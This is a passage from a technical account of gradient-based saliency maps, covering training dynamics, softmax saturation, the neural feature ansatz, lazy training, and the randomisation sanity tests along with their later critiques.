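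In the example, $\hat{w} = (1, 0, 0)$ and the remainder approaches $(0, 0.8, 0)$. The empty pixel keeps its weight but fades from the normalised map because the weight on pixel 1 keeps growing. It fades very slowly. Soudry and colleagues show that the loss falls in proportion to $1/t$, while the error in the direction falls only as $1/\log t$. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the loss in the table falls by a factor of a thousand, but the empty pixel's share only halves. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning theory, describes late training as mostly increasing the size of the weights while slowly rotating their direction.

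The identical pixels behave similarly. Under the logistic loss, if both pixels equal the label, starting weights of (0.9, −0.3) grow to about (4.4, 3.2) after 1,000 steps of size 1 and (7.9, 6.7) after a million. Swapping the two starting weights swaps the two final weights. The normalised maps of the two models approach each other but still rank the pixels in opposite order.

The result depends on the loss and the training method. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extends it to linear networks of any depth and shows that it fails for losses that approach zero too slowly as the margin grows. Soudry and colleagues note that Adam leads to a different solution. With weight decay, the raw map of the three-pixel model converges to (3.36, 0, 0).

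Ji and Telgarsky (2020) prove in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* that the normalised weights converge for deep networks built from linear, convolutional, ReLU and max-pooling layers. This had long been unclear, and they point out that without such convergence, saliency maps could keep changing however long training lasted. The theorem covers two-class problems and an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and it applies once the loss is low enough that every training example is classified correctly. It excludes networks with biases or skip connections.

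Those exclusions make the network homogeneous, which means that multiplying all weights by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$ for some fixed $L$, usually the number of layers. The gradient map grows by the same factor:

$$\nabla_x f(x; W) = \lVert W\rVert^L\, \nabla_x f\!\left(x; \frac{W}{\lVert W\rVert}\right)$$

In a five-layer network, doubling the weights makes the map 32 times as strong without changing its pattern, so comparing raw gradient sizes between checkpoints is misleading. Howard and colleagues avoid this in the elliptic-curve example by dividing each map by its largest absolute value.

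If the normalised weights converge, the normalised map usually does too, but it may not in a ReLU network, whose gradient jumps when a unit switches on or off. If an image lies exactly on the boundary between on and off in the limit, its map may never settle. The paper's proof that gradients converge assumes that they change continuously, which is true of a network with squared ReLUs but not of an ordinary ReLU network.

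Ji and Telgarsky also trained networks on CIFAR-10 far past perfect accuracy. The normalised margins settled in a version of AlexNet, an early image classifier, that met their conditions, and also in a DenseNet and a ResNet, which have biases and skip connections. They did not measure saliency maps. The theorem also allows different random starts to lead to different limits, because a deep network can have many limiting directions, whereas a separable linear problem has only one. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand found in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* that trained networks' maps vary with the random start much more in nonlinear networks than in simple linear ones.

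### Saturation of the softmax

While the gradients of the logits grow, the gradients of the probabilities can vanish. Let $p_c$ be the probability that the softmax assigns to class $c$. Its derivative, which both Woerl and colleagues and Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out, is

$$\nabla p_c = p_c \sum_{j \neq c} p_j\left(\nabla S_c - \nabla S_j\right)$$

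The probability map fades when $p_c$ is close to 1, because every other $p_j$ is then close to 0, and also when $p_c$ is close to 0, because the factor in front is then close to 0. With two classes the formula reduces to $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of the difference between the logits. In the three-pixel model, the logit map's entry for pixel 1 doubles from 6.9 to 13.8 between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, while the probability map's entry falls from 0.007 to 0.000014.

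In a single two-class map, the problem changes only the overall size, so rescaling hides it. But in an average over many images, an image with a probability of 0.5 counts 250 times as much as one with 0.999, so the average mostly describes images the network is unsure about. With more than two classes, the map's pattern also changes, because the weights $p_j$ depend on which other classes are still plausible. Once a two-class score exceeds about 17, 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds the probability to exactly 1, which can make the computed gradient exactly zero.

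For these reasons, maps from late in training should use logits. But the softmax depends only on differences between logits, so adding the same function $g(x)$ to all of them changes every logit map without changing any probability or the loss. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) uses this to show that the pattern of a logit map can be arbitrary. Lerma and Lucas give the example of a pixel that raises all logits equally, which can be the brightest point of the logit map even though it has no effect on the classification.

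Ordinary training can leave such a shared component behind. In a linear softmax classifier, a training image changes the weights of class $c$ by a multiple of $(t_c - p_c)\,x$, where $t_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These differences add up to zero over the classes, so without weight decay the sum of the classes' weight vectors never changes. In a ten-class model, the average of the ten logit maps is therefore exactly the same noise after training as before. Its standard deviation is about a third of the starting weights' standard deviation, and unlike the leftover noise in the last section, it also covers pixels that vary and carry information. In a deep network, the sum of the last layer's weight vectors stays fixed in the same way, but the layers below change.

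Lerma and Lucas conclude that probabilities are generally the better choice, except for methods such as Grad-CAM that are prone to vanishing gradients. Integrated Gradients is less affected because part of its path usually passes through less certain predictions. They suggest the logarithm of the probability as a third option. The shared component does not affect its gradient, but the gradient still contains a factor of $1 - p_c$, so it shrinks when the network is confidently right.

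The logarithm of the odds, $\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$, avoids both problems. Dividing $\nabla p_c$ by $p_c(1-p_c)$ gives

$$\nabla \log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c} = \sum_{j\neq c}\frac{p_j}{1-p_c}\left(\nabla S_c - \nabla S_j\right)$$

The weights on the right add up to 1, so the map is an average of differences between logit maps. It doesn't vanish as the network becomes certain, and any function added to all the logits cancels. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) derives a similar sum of differences for Grad-CAM with probabilities. A region that raises the logits of two plausible classes by the same amount adds nothing to the comparison between them, which is useful when an image contains more than one object.

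### How training changes the first layer

In a deep network, the map depends on all the layers, but gradients reach the pixels only through the first layer. If $W_1$ is the first layer's weight matrix and $g(x)$ is the gradient of $f$ with respect to that layer's outputs before the ReLU, then $\nabla f(x) = W_1^\top g(x)$. A pixel with small first-layer weights can therefore have a large gradient only if $g(x)$ is large.

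Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) study this connection in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* with a matrix called the average gradient outer product:

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top$$

Each diagonal entry of $G$ is the average squared gradient at one pixel, so the diagonal is a saliency map for the whole data set. The other entries measure how the gradients at two pixels vary together. The neural feature ansatz is the hypothesis that training makes $W_1^\top W_1$ proportional to $G$. Later papers use a power of $G$ instead. The diagonal of $W_1^\top W_1$ contains the total squared first-layer weight of each pixel, so the hypothesis implies that a network puts large weights on the pixels its output is most sensitive to.

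Training on a single image shows how this can happen. A gradient step adds a multiple of $g(x)\,x^\top$ to $W_1$. If $W_1$ started at zero, every row is now a multiple of the image $x$, and so is the gradient map. Both $W_1^\top W_1$ and $G$ are then proportional to $x x^\top$. With many images, the contributions of pixels that vary with the label add up, while those of unrelated pixels tend to cancel. Random initialization adds another term to $W_1^\top W_1$, which makes its match with $G$ less exact.

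Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained two networks to detect glasses in photographs of faces, keeping the first layer of one network fixed at its random weights. Both fitted the training data equally well, but the one with a trainable first layer made far fewer errors on new faces, and its $W_1^\top W_1$ showed the shape of a pair of glasses. For four other attributes, including smiles and neckties, the correlation between $W_1^\top W_1$ and $G$ was at least 0.97.

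Such a correlation doesn't show that the network has learned anything useful, because part of it follows from the formula $\nabla f = W_1^\top g$. One of the paper's theorems derives the proportionality for any fixed first layer, including a random one, if the later layers are random and very wide and the inputs are Gaussian noise. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) gives an example with five linear layers in which the similarity was 0.915 before training and 1.000 afterwards. A change in the pattern, such as the appearance of the glasses, is what shows learning.

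The pattern may also differ from the one a person expects. A network that detected lipstick with 91 per cent accuracy had its largest gradients around the eyes. Replacing the lips in all test photographs with those of one person lowered the accuracy by 4 percentage points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27. The map correctly showed that the network relied on something around the eyes that goes along with lipstick.

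In another of their experiments, the training set had 500 aeroplanes and 53 trucks, and a small star in the corner of each image was black or white depending on the class. The network soon reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy on the training images but only about 80 per cent on new ones, and the star was not yet prominent in $G$. With further training the star became prominent, and accuracy on new images rose to 99.4 per cent. A saliency warm-up that ended when training accuracy levelled off would therefore have ended too early. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also remark that the features a network selects early in training can be uninformative, because the selection is based on a partly trained predictor.

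Tansley and colleagues prove the ansatz $W_1^\top W_1 = G^{1/L}$ for linear networks with $L$ layers. It holds throughout training if the starting weights of neighbouring layers satisfy a balance condition. Otherwise, weight decay removes the imbalance exponentially fast. They also show that the ansatz can fail in nonlinear networks. Representing $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ requires separate units for the two inputs, so the off-diagonal entries of $W_1^\top W_1$ are zero, while those of $G$ are not, because the gradients for both inputs are often nonzero together. This failure is harmless for a saliency map, since the two inputs have equal diagonal entries in each matrix and so count as equally important.

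Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) replace the hypothesis with an exact result in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*. It applies to networks trained with weight decay, once the gradient of the regularised loss with respect to the layer's weights is exactly zero. For the first layer, the diagonal of their formula is

$$\text{total squared weight of pixel } i = -\frac{1}{\lambda}\cdot \text{average of } x_i\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i}$$

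where $\ell$ is the loss on one training image. The right-hand side is a gradient-times-input map of the loss with its sign reversed, averaged over the training set. If a pixel is always zero, its first-layer weights must be zero as well, whatever their starting values. In the three-pixel model, the formula gives about 11.3 for pixel 1, the square of its final weight of 3.36.

However, the theorem requires true convergence, and the loss on the labels can be flat long before weight decay has removed the leftovers, as in the example of 35 epochs per halving. Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained fully connected ReLU networks with five hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until convergence and found that their formula generally matched $W_1^\top W_1$ better than $G$ did. They also constructed cases in which $G$ was almost unrelated to the learned weights.

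### When the weights barely move

Some networks fit their training data while every weight stays close to its starting value. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) calls this lazy training and shows that it occurs in a two-layer ReLU network when the starting weights are large. Very wide networks behave the same way. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 digits for 131,072 steps. The relative change in the first and last layers was inversely proportional to the square root of the width, so a network 100 times as wide changed a tenth as much. The output and the gradient map still change, because many tiny weight changes add up, but the first layer stays essentially random and does not learn to emphasise the informative pixels.

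For this regime, Lee and colleagues split the trained function into a part learned from the labels and a part inherited from the initial network. With a squared loss and training to convergence, the inherited part is

$$\gamma(x) = f_0(x) - \Theta(x, X)\,\Theta(X, X)^{-1} f_0(X)$$

Here $f_0$ is the untrained network's function and $X$ is the set of training images. The neural tangent kernel, $\Theta$, measures how much a training step on one image changes the output for another. The second term is a smooth function that equals $f_0$ at the training images, so $\gamma$ is what remains of the random initial function after subtracting this interpolation.

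On every training image, $\gamma$ is zero, so the network can fit the labels perfectly. But the gradient map depends on the function's slope, not its value, and the gradient of $\gamma$ is generally not zero even on training images. A lazily trained network can therefore have zero loss and still have initialisation noise in the map of an image it has memorised.

According to the formula, the training program can remove this noise by keeping a frozen copy of the initial network and subtracting its output from that of the network in training. The combined function then starts at zero everywhere, so $\gamma$ disappears and the function's map contains only the learned part. In the three-pixel model, this is the same as starting from $w = (0, 0, 0)$, and pixels 2 and 3 keep a score of exactly zero throughout training.

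## Randomisation tests: what happens to a map when learning is destroyed

An untrained network can also help test saliency methods. If a method gives nearly the same map for a trained network and for a copy whose learning has been destroyed, the map can reflect little of what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues based two tests on this idea in 2018. One replaces the trained weights with random numbers. The other trains a second network on shuffled labels, so that there is no general pattern for it to learn.

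### How the tests work

The parameter randomisation test starts with a trained network and its map for one image and one class. The tester replaces some or all of the weights with random numbers, computes the map again for the same image and class, and measures how similar the two maps are.

Replacing all the weights at once with random values gives an untrained network with the same architecture. In cascading randomisation, the tester randomises the top layer, which produces the logits, then randomises one more layer at a time down to the input, computing a new map at each stage. This shows how much of the network must be randomised before the map changes. Independent randomisation replaces the weights of a single layer and leaves the others trained, which shows how much the map depends on that layer alone.

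Adebayo and colleagues applied the test to Inception v3, a network trained on the photograph collection ImageNet. The correct label was among its top five predictions for 93.9 per cent of test images. They randomised the network in 17 stages, each of which reset the weights, biases and batch-normalisation values in one part of it. They also tested a small convolutional network and a fully connected one on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes. On MNIST these networks had test accuracies of 99.2 and 98.7 per cent. They drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

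In the label randomisation test, the tester shuffles the training labels, trains a network until it reproduces more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels, and compares its maps on test images with those of a network of the same architecture trained on the original labels. Adebayo and colleagues ran this test only on the small networks. Both networks have finished training, so a difference between their maps can't be due to one of them being untrained.

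### Measuring whether a map has changed

Adebayo and colleagues used four measures of similarity between maps. Two are versions of the Spearman rank correlation, which ranks the pixels of each map by score and compares the rankings. It is 1 if the rankings are the same and about 0 if they are unrelated. One version uses the signed scores and the other their absolute values. The third measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of the two maps, and is 1 for identical maps. The fourth correlates the two maps' histograms of gradients, which record the directions of brightness changes in each 16-by-16 cell. These gradients are changes in brightness across the map, not derivatives of the network.

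To find out what a low value looks like, they compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise. All four averages were within 0.002 of zero.

High values are harder to interpret, especially for absolute scores. In the earlier example of an image that is four fifths black, multiplied by two sets of random gradients, the Spearman correlation of the absolute scores is about 0.98 even though the gradients are unrelated. This is because the black pixels tie for last place in both maps and all the other pixels rank above them. The correlation of the signed scores is zero, because each bright pixel is equally likely to be positive or negative in either map.

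### Which maps changed

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights were random, so both methods passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps hardly changed when the upper layers were randomised. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, pixel by pixel, to add fine detail. For example, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays. Its Guided Backpropagation map was practically indistinguishable from that of a copy with completely random weights.

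After randomisation, the maps from gradient times input and Integrated Gradients still showed the outline of the object, and their absolute scores remained correlated with the original ones. But the correlation between the signed scores fell to about zero. As in the random linear model, the outline comes from the image itself. Somebody who looks at a heatmap of absolute scores would therefore conclude that the map had survived, even though the network's contribution to it was lost.

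The label test can expose the same problem. A digit's outline can stay visible in an Integrated Gradients map even if the network has memorised arbitrary labels.

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that a method that fails the tests is unsuitable for tasks that depend on the model or the data, such as debugging a network or finding outliers in a data set. They acknowledge that its maps might still contain information about the architecture, which randomisation does not change.

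### Why Guided Backpropagation changes so little

As noted earlier, Guided Backpropagation roughly returns the input image on an untrained convolutional network. The calculation behind this result also shows what happens when a tester randomises the upper layers.

Consider one hidden layer of random filters and a random fully connected layer above it. At a given image patch, $n$ filters are active, each with $p$ weights. Guided Backpropagation adds up the active filters, each multiplied by its top-layer weight if that weight is positive and by zero otherwise. New top-layer weights change the multipliers, but none of them can be negative. For normally distributed weights, the cosine similarity between the patch's contributions to the old and new maps is approximately

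$$\frac{p + \frac{2}{\pi}(n-1)}{\pi p + \frac{2}{\pi}(n-1)}$$

A value of 1 means the same pattern and 0 means unrelated patterns. With 1,000 colour filters of 3 by 3 pixels, $p$ is 27 and $n$ is about 500, so the similarity is 0.86. If the filters are redrawn too, the similarity is still 0.79, because both sums point roughly towards the image patch. For the plain gradient, whose multipliers can have either sign, the average similarity is zero in both cases.

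This calculation assumes that filters are spread evenly over all directions, which is no longer true after training. Nie and colleagues argue that, for a trained network, Guided Backpropagation returns part of the image. Filters in the first trained layer mostly detect edges, so flat patches activate few of them and disappear from the map. Higher layers remove more patches, often leaving the outline of the main object, which makes the map look like a good explanation.

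The choice of class has little effect on which patches remain. In a trained VGG-16, the weights leading into any two units of the first fully connected layer have nearly the same narrow bell-shaped distribution. Nie and colleagues infer from this that Guided Backpropagation gives nearly the same picture for every unit in that layer. Combining these pictures with positive multipliers gives the same picture again, whichever class the multipliers come from.

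They checked this with experiments much like the parameter randomisation test. In one, they loaded trained weights into VGG-16 from the bottom up to a chosen layer and left everything above it random. Once the trained part reached the fifth and last group of convolutional layers, the map looked almost the same as in the fully trained network, even though the fully connected layers, which turn the detected patterns into class scores, were still random.

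Another experiment randomised one layer at a time. A random first layer blurred the map, a random layer in the third group left much of the background visible, and a random layer in the fifth group had little effect. The map therefore depends on trained weights, but mainly on those of the early layers.

In a third experiment, Nie and colleagues kept the weights fixed and changed the prediction. They altered a photograph of a panda so that it looked the same but VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a type of fur hat. The plain gradient map changed considerably, while the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

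*When Explanations Lie* (2019) finds similar behaviour in other methods that replace the gradient with a modified score. Of the eight it examines, only one, DeepLIFT, has maps that depend on the parameters of the later layers. For several of the others, the explanation is that each backward step multiplies the scores by a matrix without negative entries. Take the matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

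and two sets of scores from the top of the network, (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have nothing in common. One multiplication turns them into (2, 1) and (1, 2), with a cosine similarity of 0.8. A second gives (5, 4) and (4, 5), with a similarity of 0.98, and a third gives (14, 13) and (13, 14), with a similarity of 0.997. After enough layers, the information from the top can change only the overall size of the map. In mathematical terms, the product of the matrices approaches a matrix of rank one.

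Guided Backpropagation, by contrast, keeps the negative weights in each layer's matrix. Its insensitivity to randomisation comes from the extra ReLU on the backward pass.

*When Explanations Lie* also reports a bug in the original code of Adebayo and colleagues, which left the Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps unchanged even when the early layers were randomised. The published maps therefore exaggerate how insensitive these methods are to randomisation. But the insensitivity to later layers is real, since it also appears in the experiments of Nie and colleagues.

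### Chest X-rays

In medicine, researchers often use saliency maps to locate abnormalities, so a map that ignores the trained weights could mislead a doctor. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, applied cascading randomisation to Inception v3 networks trained to detect pneumonia and pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) in chest X-rays. The area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0.5 for guessing, was 0.936 for pneumonia and 0.889 for pneumothorax with the trained weights, and 0.5 with random weights.

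To set a threshold for how much a map should change, they calculated each method's average SSIM between the trained network's maps of 50 random pairs of X-rays. A method passed if randomising the weights changed its maps at least as much as switching to another patient's X-ray did. The table gives the SSIM between the maps of the trained and fully random networks. XRAI builds on Integrated Gradients and scores whole regions of the image.

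| Method | Pneumothorax, SSIM | Pneumothorax, threshold | Pneumonia, SSIM | Pneumonia, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.250 (fail) | 0.239 | 0.173 (pass) | 0.200 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.565 (fail) | 0.314 | 0.253 (pass) | 0.315 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.306 (fail) | 0.239 | 0.230 (fail) | 0.212 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 0.567 (fail) | 0.501 | 0.324 (pass) | 0.600 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.430 (pass) | 0.435 | 0.369 (pass) | 0.542 |
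| XRAI | 0.814 (fail) | 0.631 | 0.723 (fail) | 0.646 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.355 (pass) | 0.359 | 0.234 (pass) | 0.299 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.409 (pass) | 0.627 | 0.494 (pass) | 0.564 |

For pneumothorax, the plain gradient fails the test and Guided Backpropagation passes, the reverse of the original result, but both margins are tiny (0.011 and 0.004). Guided Backpropagation also stayed above its threshold until the lowest layer was randomised, which fits the finding that its maps depend mainly on the early layers. The result is therefore only weak evidence against the plain gradient, and it gives no real support to Guided Backpropagation.

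The threshold is easier to pass for methods whose maps look alike for every patient. For pneumonia, Integrated Gradients fails with a similarity of 0.230 and Guided Grad-CAM passes with 0.494, even though randomisation changed Guided Grad-CAM's maps less.

Arun and colleagues also measured how well the high-scoring pixels matched the areas that experts had marked, which comes closer to testing whether a map is task-informative. Their score, the area under the precision-recall curve, is higher for maps that cover the marked area and little else. XRAI did best for pneumonia, with 0.519, although it had failed the randomisation test on both data sets. Using the average of all the marked boxes as the map for every patient scored 0.465, which was higher than every method except XRAI.

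SmoothGrad and smoothed Integrated Gradients both passed the randomisation test, meaning that their maps changed when the network's training was destroyed. But on the same data, their maps of the random network matched the boxes marking pneumonia better than their maps of the trained network did.

### Object detectors

An object detector names each object in an image and draws a box around it, so a saliency map can explain either the name or the position of an edge of the box. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) applied the parameter randomisation test to three detectors (EfficientDet-D0, SSD and Faster R-CNN), using 15 photographs. The saliency methods were Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad.

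They judged the maps of the fully random detectors by eye, using six criteria worth plus or minus one point each. For example, a map lost a point if it looked like the output of an edge detector and gained one if its texture had changed. A map that met any criterion got an extra point, so the maximum was 7.

| Detector | Guided Backpropagation | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
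| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

SmoothGrad made no difference to these scores. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the saliency method. They explain part of this by noting that EfficientDet-D0 contains no ReLUs, so Guided Backpropagation has nothing to modify and works like the plain gradient. Guided Backpropagation's perfect score on this detector therefore doesn't show that it is sensitive to the weights of a detector with ReLUs.

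Faster R-CNN scored badly because the map from its randomised version had a checkerboard pattern, similar to the regular grid that a filter with a stride of 2 creates on a uniform image. This pattern kept the SSIM between the trained and random maps high, even though the grid shifted across the image. Padmanabhan and colleagues inconsistently state that all the methods pass, because the highlighted pixels, texture and SSIM changed, and also describe Faster R-CNN as failing. Both verdicts are possible because there is no agreed threshold for passing.

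For the label test, they trained two SSD detectors on sonar images of rubbish on the seabed, one with the correct labels and the other with random labels and noisy box coordinates. They trained the second until its mean average precision, a standard score for detectors, reached 80 per cent on the training images. All the methods gave different maps for the two detectors, so none failed. But for some objects, only the texture and strength of the map changed, which is a much weaker result than a change in the highlighted parts.

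### Comparing random networks with one another

Low similarity between the maps of a trained and a random network is easier to interpret when compared with the similarity between the maps of two random networks. Two random networks can produce similar maps because they share an architecture and an input. *GNN-VIEW* (Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues, 2026) includes this comparison in a test of a weather model similar to GraphCast, a neural network that forecasts global weather by passing information along the connections of a graph.

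The model receives two past states of the atmosphere, six hours apart, and predicts the state six hours after the second. A saliency map explains a single predicted number, such as the temperature at one place and altitude, and scores about 4.8 million input values. Lucatelli and colleagues replaced all the weights at once, with five different random seeds, and compared four pairs:

- the trained network's map with a random network's map
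- the maps of two random networks
- the trained network's map with the input
- a random network's map with the input

They replaced Spearman correlation with Pearson correlation. The model's predictions depend mostly on nearby places, so almost all the scores are close to zero, which would make Spearman correlations high for the same reason as in the black-background example. They also ranked the 166 input fields (each one variable at one time) by their share of the total score and compared the rankings.

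For forecasts of temperature and rain during Hurricane Laura in 2020, the random networks' Integrated Gradients maps were always more similar to one another than to the trained network's map. The field rankings gave the same result. The pattern also held for 50 randomly chosen predictions and for 50 with especially large errors. Gradient times input did about as well as Integrated Gradients.

This comparison shows that training affected the map, which the original test could not establish. If training had no effect, the trained network's map would be as similar to the random networks' maps as those are to one another, but it is less similar. The control matters in this model because a direct connection passes the most recent value of the predicted variable to the output even when all the weights are random.

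The good result for Integrated Gradients can be reconciled with the findings of Adebayo and colleagues. The Pearson correlation compares signed scores, and in the original tests the signed correlation for Integrated Gradients also fell to about zero. The inputs also differ. The weather model receives deviations from the average, whereas an MNIST digit has a large background of exact zeros, which multiplying by the input copies into every map. Lucatelli and colleagues found almost no correlation between the spatial patterns of their maps and inputs.

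As well as randomisation, they used a deletion test, in which they set the highest-scoring inputs to their average values and measured how much the prediction changed. It changed more than when they removed inputs in random order. This is direct evidence that the map highlights inputs the trained model uses, which no comparison with a random network can provide.

### What a pass or a failure means

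Both tests evaluate a saliency method and use the network whose learning has been destroyed only for comparison. If the gradient map of an untrained network is noise, that counts in favour of the gradient method, because the map has changed along with the network.

A method that fails a randomisation test gives similar maps for networks that have learned very different things. Its maps therefore can't show what the trained network learned, however well they seem to fit the object. Sarpong and Commey (2026) still list failed sanity checks among the common problems of attribution methods. However, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the images used in the tests can cause a method to fail.

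A pass means only that the map changes. A method could use a network's weights to seed a random number generator and draw its map from the generator. Changing any weight would give a completely new map, so the method would pass every version of both tests, but its maps would contain no information about which pixels matter. A pass therefore doesn't establish that a map is faithful, task-informative or reproducible.

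Passing the test also doesn't show when in training a map becomes usable. After one training step, the gradient map of the three-pixel model from the last section is (0.58, 0.80, −0.38), which gives the highest score to a pixel that is always empty. Replacing the weights with random ones might give (−0.3, 0.1, 0.6), a very different map, so the gradient method passes. It also passes after 1,000 steps, when the informative pixel has by far the highest score. It would even pass at step 0, when the network is untrained and its weights are as random as their replacements.

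## What the randomisation tests assume, and how they have been revised

A method fails the parameter randomisation test if it produces similar maps for a trained network and an untrained one. Concluding that the method is at fault requires four assumptions: that the untrained network contains nothing useful for a map to show, that the two networks should have different maps, that the similarity score measures change fairly, and that randomising the weights from the top down removes what the network learned. Critics have challenged all four, and some of the original conclusions depend on them more than others do.

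### Untrained networks that find objects

Convolutional networks can locate objects before any training. In *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, Cao and Wu (2021) gave photographs to untrained networks and, at each position, summed the outputs of all the filters in the last convolutional layer. For ResNet-50, a 50-layer network with skip connections, this gives a 7 by 7 grid. Cells above the grid's average count as the object. The box around them is correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two boxes cover together. The table gives the percentage of correct boxes for ImageNet and for CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs.

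| Network and heatmap | ImageNet, untrained | ImageNet, trained | Birds, untrained | Birds, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, sum of filter outputs | 48.2 | 51.9 | 41.8 | 44.8 |
| ViT-Base, sum of outputs | 40.5 | 50.9 | 31.9 | 48.6 |
| ResNet-50, outputs weighted by class | 33.8 | 52.9 | 26.0 | 50.0 |

A box around the whole image is correct for 38.8 per cent of the ImageNet photographs and 19.1 per cent of the birds, because many photographs contain one large object. The untrained ResNet-50 beats this by 9.4 and 22.7 percentage points, and the trained one by 13.1 and 25.7. With this procedure, the untrained network therefore has most of the trained network's advantage over the whole-image box.

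Cao and Wu suggest that backgrounds have less texture than objects, and that ReLUs are more likely to switch off in areas without texture as the network gets deeper. Background positions would then have more zeros and so a lower sum. Two of their experiments support this. Replacing the ReLUs with the arctangent function, which levels off for large inputs, lowered the untrained network's results to 36.6 and 18.1 per cent, and keeping only the first of its five stages lowered them to 41.3 and 30.5. But softplus, a smooth version of ReLU whose output is never exactly zero, gave 51.0 and 51.6 per cent, better than ReLU itself, so exact zeros can't be the whole explanation. Cao and Wu note that all the functions that worked well shrink negative inputs and let positive ones grow without limit, and this may be enough to produce the effect.

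ViT-Base is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and combines them using attention instead of convolutions. It gains much more from training than ResNet-50, and Cao and Wu conclude that the tendency to find objects belongs to convolutional networks. The evidence for this is mixed, because the untrained transformer hardly beats the whole-image box on ImageNet but beats it by 12.8 points on the birds. An untrained VGG-16, which is convolutional, also reaches only 40.8 per cent on ImageNet.

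None of these heatmaps is computed from gradients, and the plain sums don't depend on a class either. The last row of the table is closer to a saliency map for a class, because it multiplies each filter's output by that filter's weight for the class before adding. ResNet-50 averages each filter's output over the image and then applies a single linear layer, so Grad-CAM would use the same weights up to a constant factor. When these weights are random, the heatmap does worse on ImageNet than the whole-image box, probably because strongly active positions get large scores of random sign, so the object can be the darkest part of the map.

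The finding is therefore compatible with a noisy gradient map on the same untrained network. It matters for methods whose maps follow the activations. Those maps can look alike before and after training simply because the network responds most strongly to the object in both states. Inception v3, the network in the original ImageNet tests, is among the untrained networks that do this best, with 52.2 per cent. In an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had themselves conjectured that low-level features, strongly shaped by the architecture, dominate the maps. They did not assume that a random network has no structured response, but their test still counts any resulting similarity against the saliency method.

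### When both networks should have the same map

An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map of a trained network highlights the digit. A map of a random network that responds to any structure in the image also highlights it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the similarity of these two maps cannot be used to judge the method that produced them.

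They put the argument in terms of cause and effect. The saliency map depends on the image and on the model, which is either trained or random. The task, meaning the kind of images and the labels that go with them, influences both, because it determines which images the tester uses and what the trained model has learned. It is a confounder, a common cause that can distort the apparent effect of the model on the map. The standard remedy is to compare the maps separately for each task and then average:

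$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \Pr(t \mid x)\,\bigl[S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\bigr]$$

Here $S$ is the saliency map, $M_t$ is the model trained on task $t$, $M'$ is the random model, and $\Pr(t \mid x)$ is the probability that image $x$ comes from task $t$. The original test uses only ordinary tasks, in which the labelled object is usually the only prominent thing in the image.

Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's map. In one, they deleted the bottom half of 50 per cent of the MNIST digits and trained a network to recognise which images were incomplete. Its Guided Backpropagation maps of ordinary digits clearly differed from those of a random network. In another, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to classify what had been added and a second to classify the digit, and both reached 99 per cent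 accuracy. Each network's maps highlighted the object it was trained to classify.

In the test on photographs, each image combined two small ImageNet pictures, one from a group of five classes that included espresso and one from another group that included baboon. The correct label was always the class of the picture from the first group. A ResNet-18 with random weights and one trained only on ordinary ImageNet gave maps that covered both pictures. After further training on the pairs, to an accuracy of about 77 per cent, the maps covered only the picture that determined the label. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation gave this result, so both pass the test.

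The evidence consists of example maps rather than similarity scores, but the examples do refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the model on every task. They do not address a narrower complaint, supported by the experiments of Nie and colleagues, that Guided Backpropagation gives almost the same picture whichever class the user selects. The baboon in the paired photographs is irrelevant to every possible answer, so the network can learn to suppress it in layers that serve all the classes. Testing whether the map depends on the selected class would take a photograph of two objects that are both possible answers, such as an espresso and a banana, and a separate map for each.

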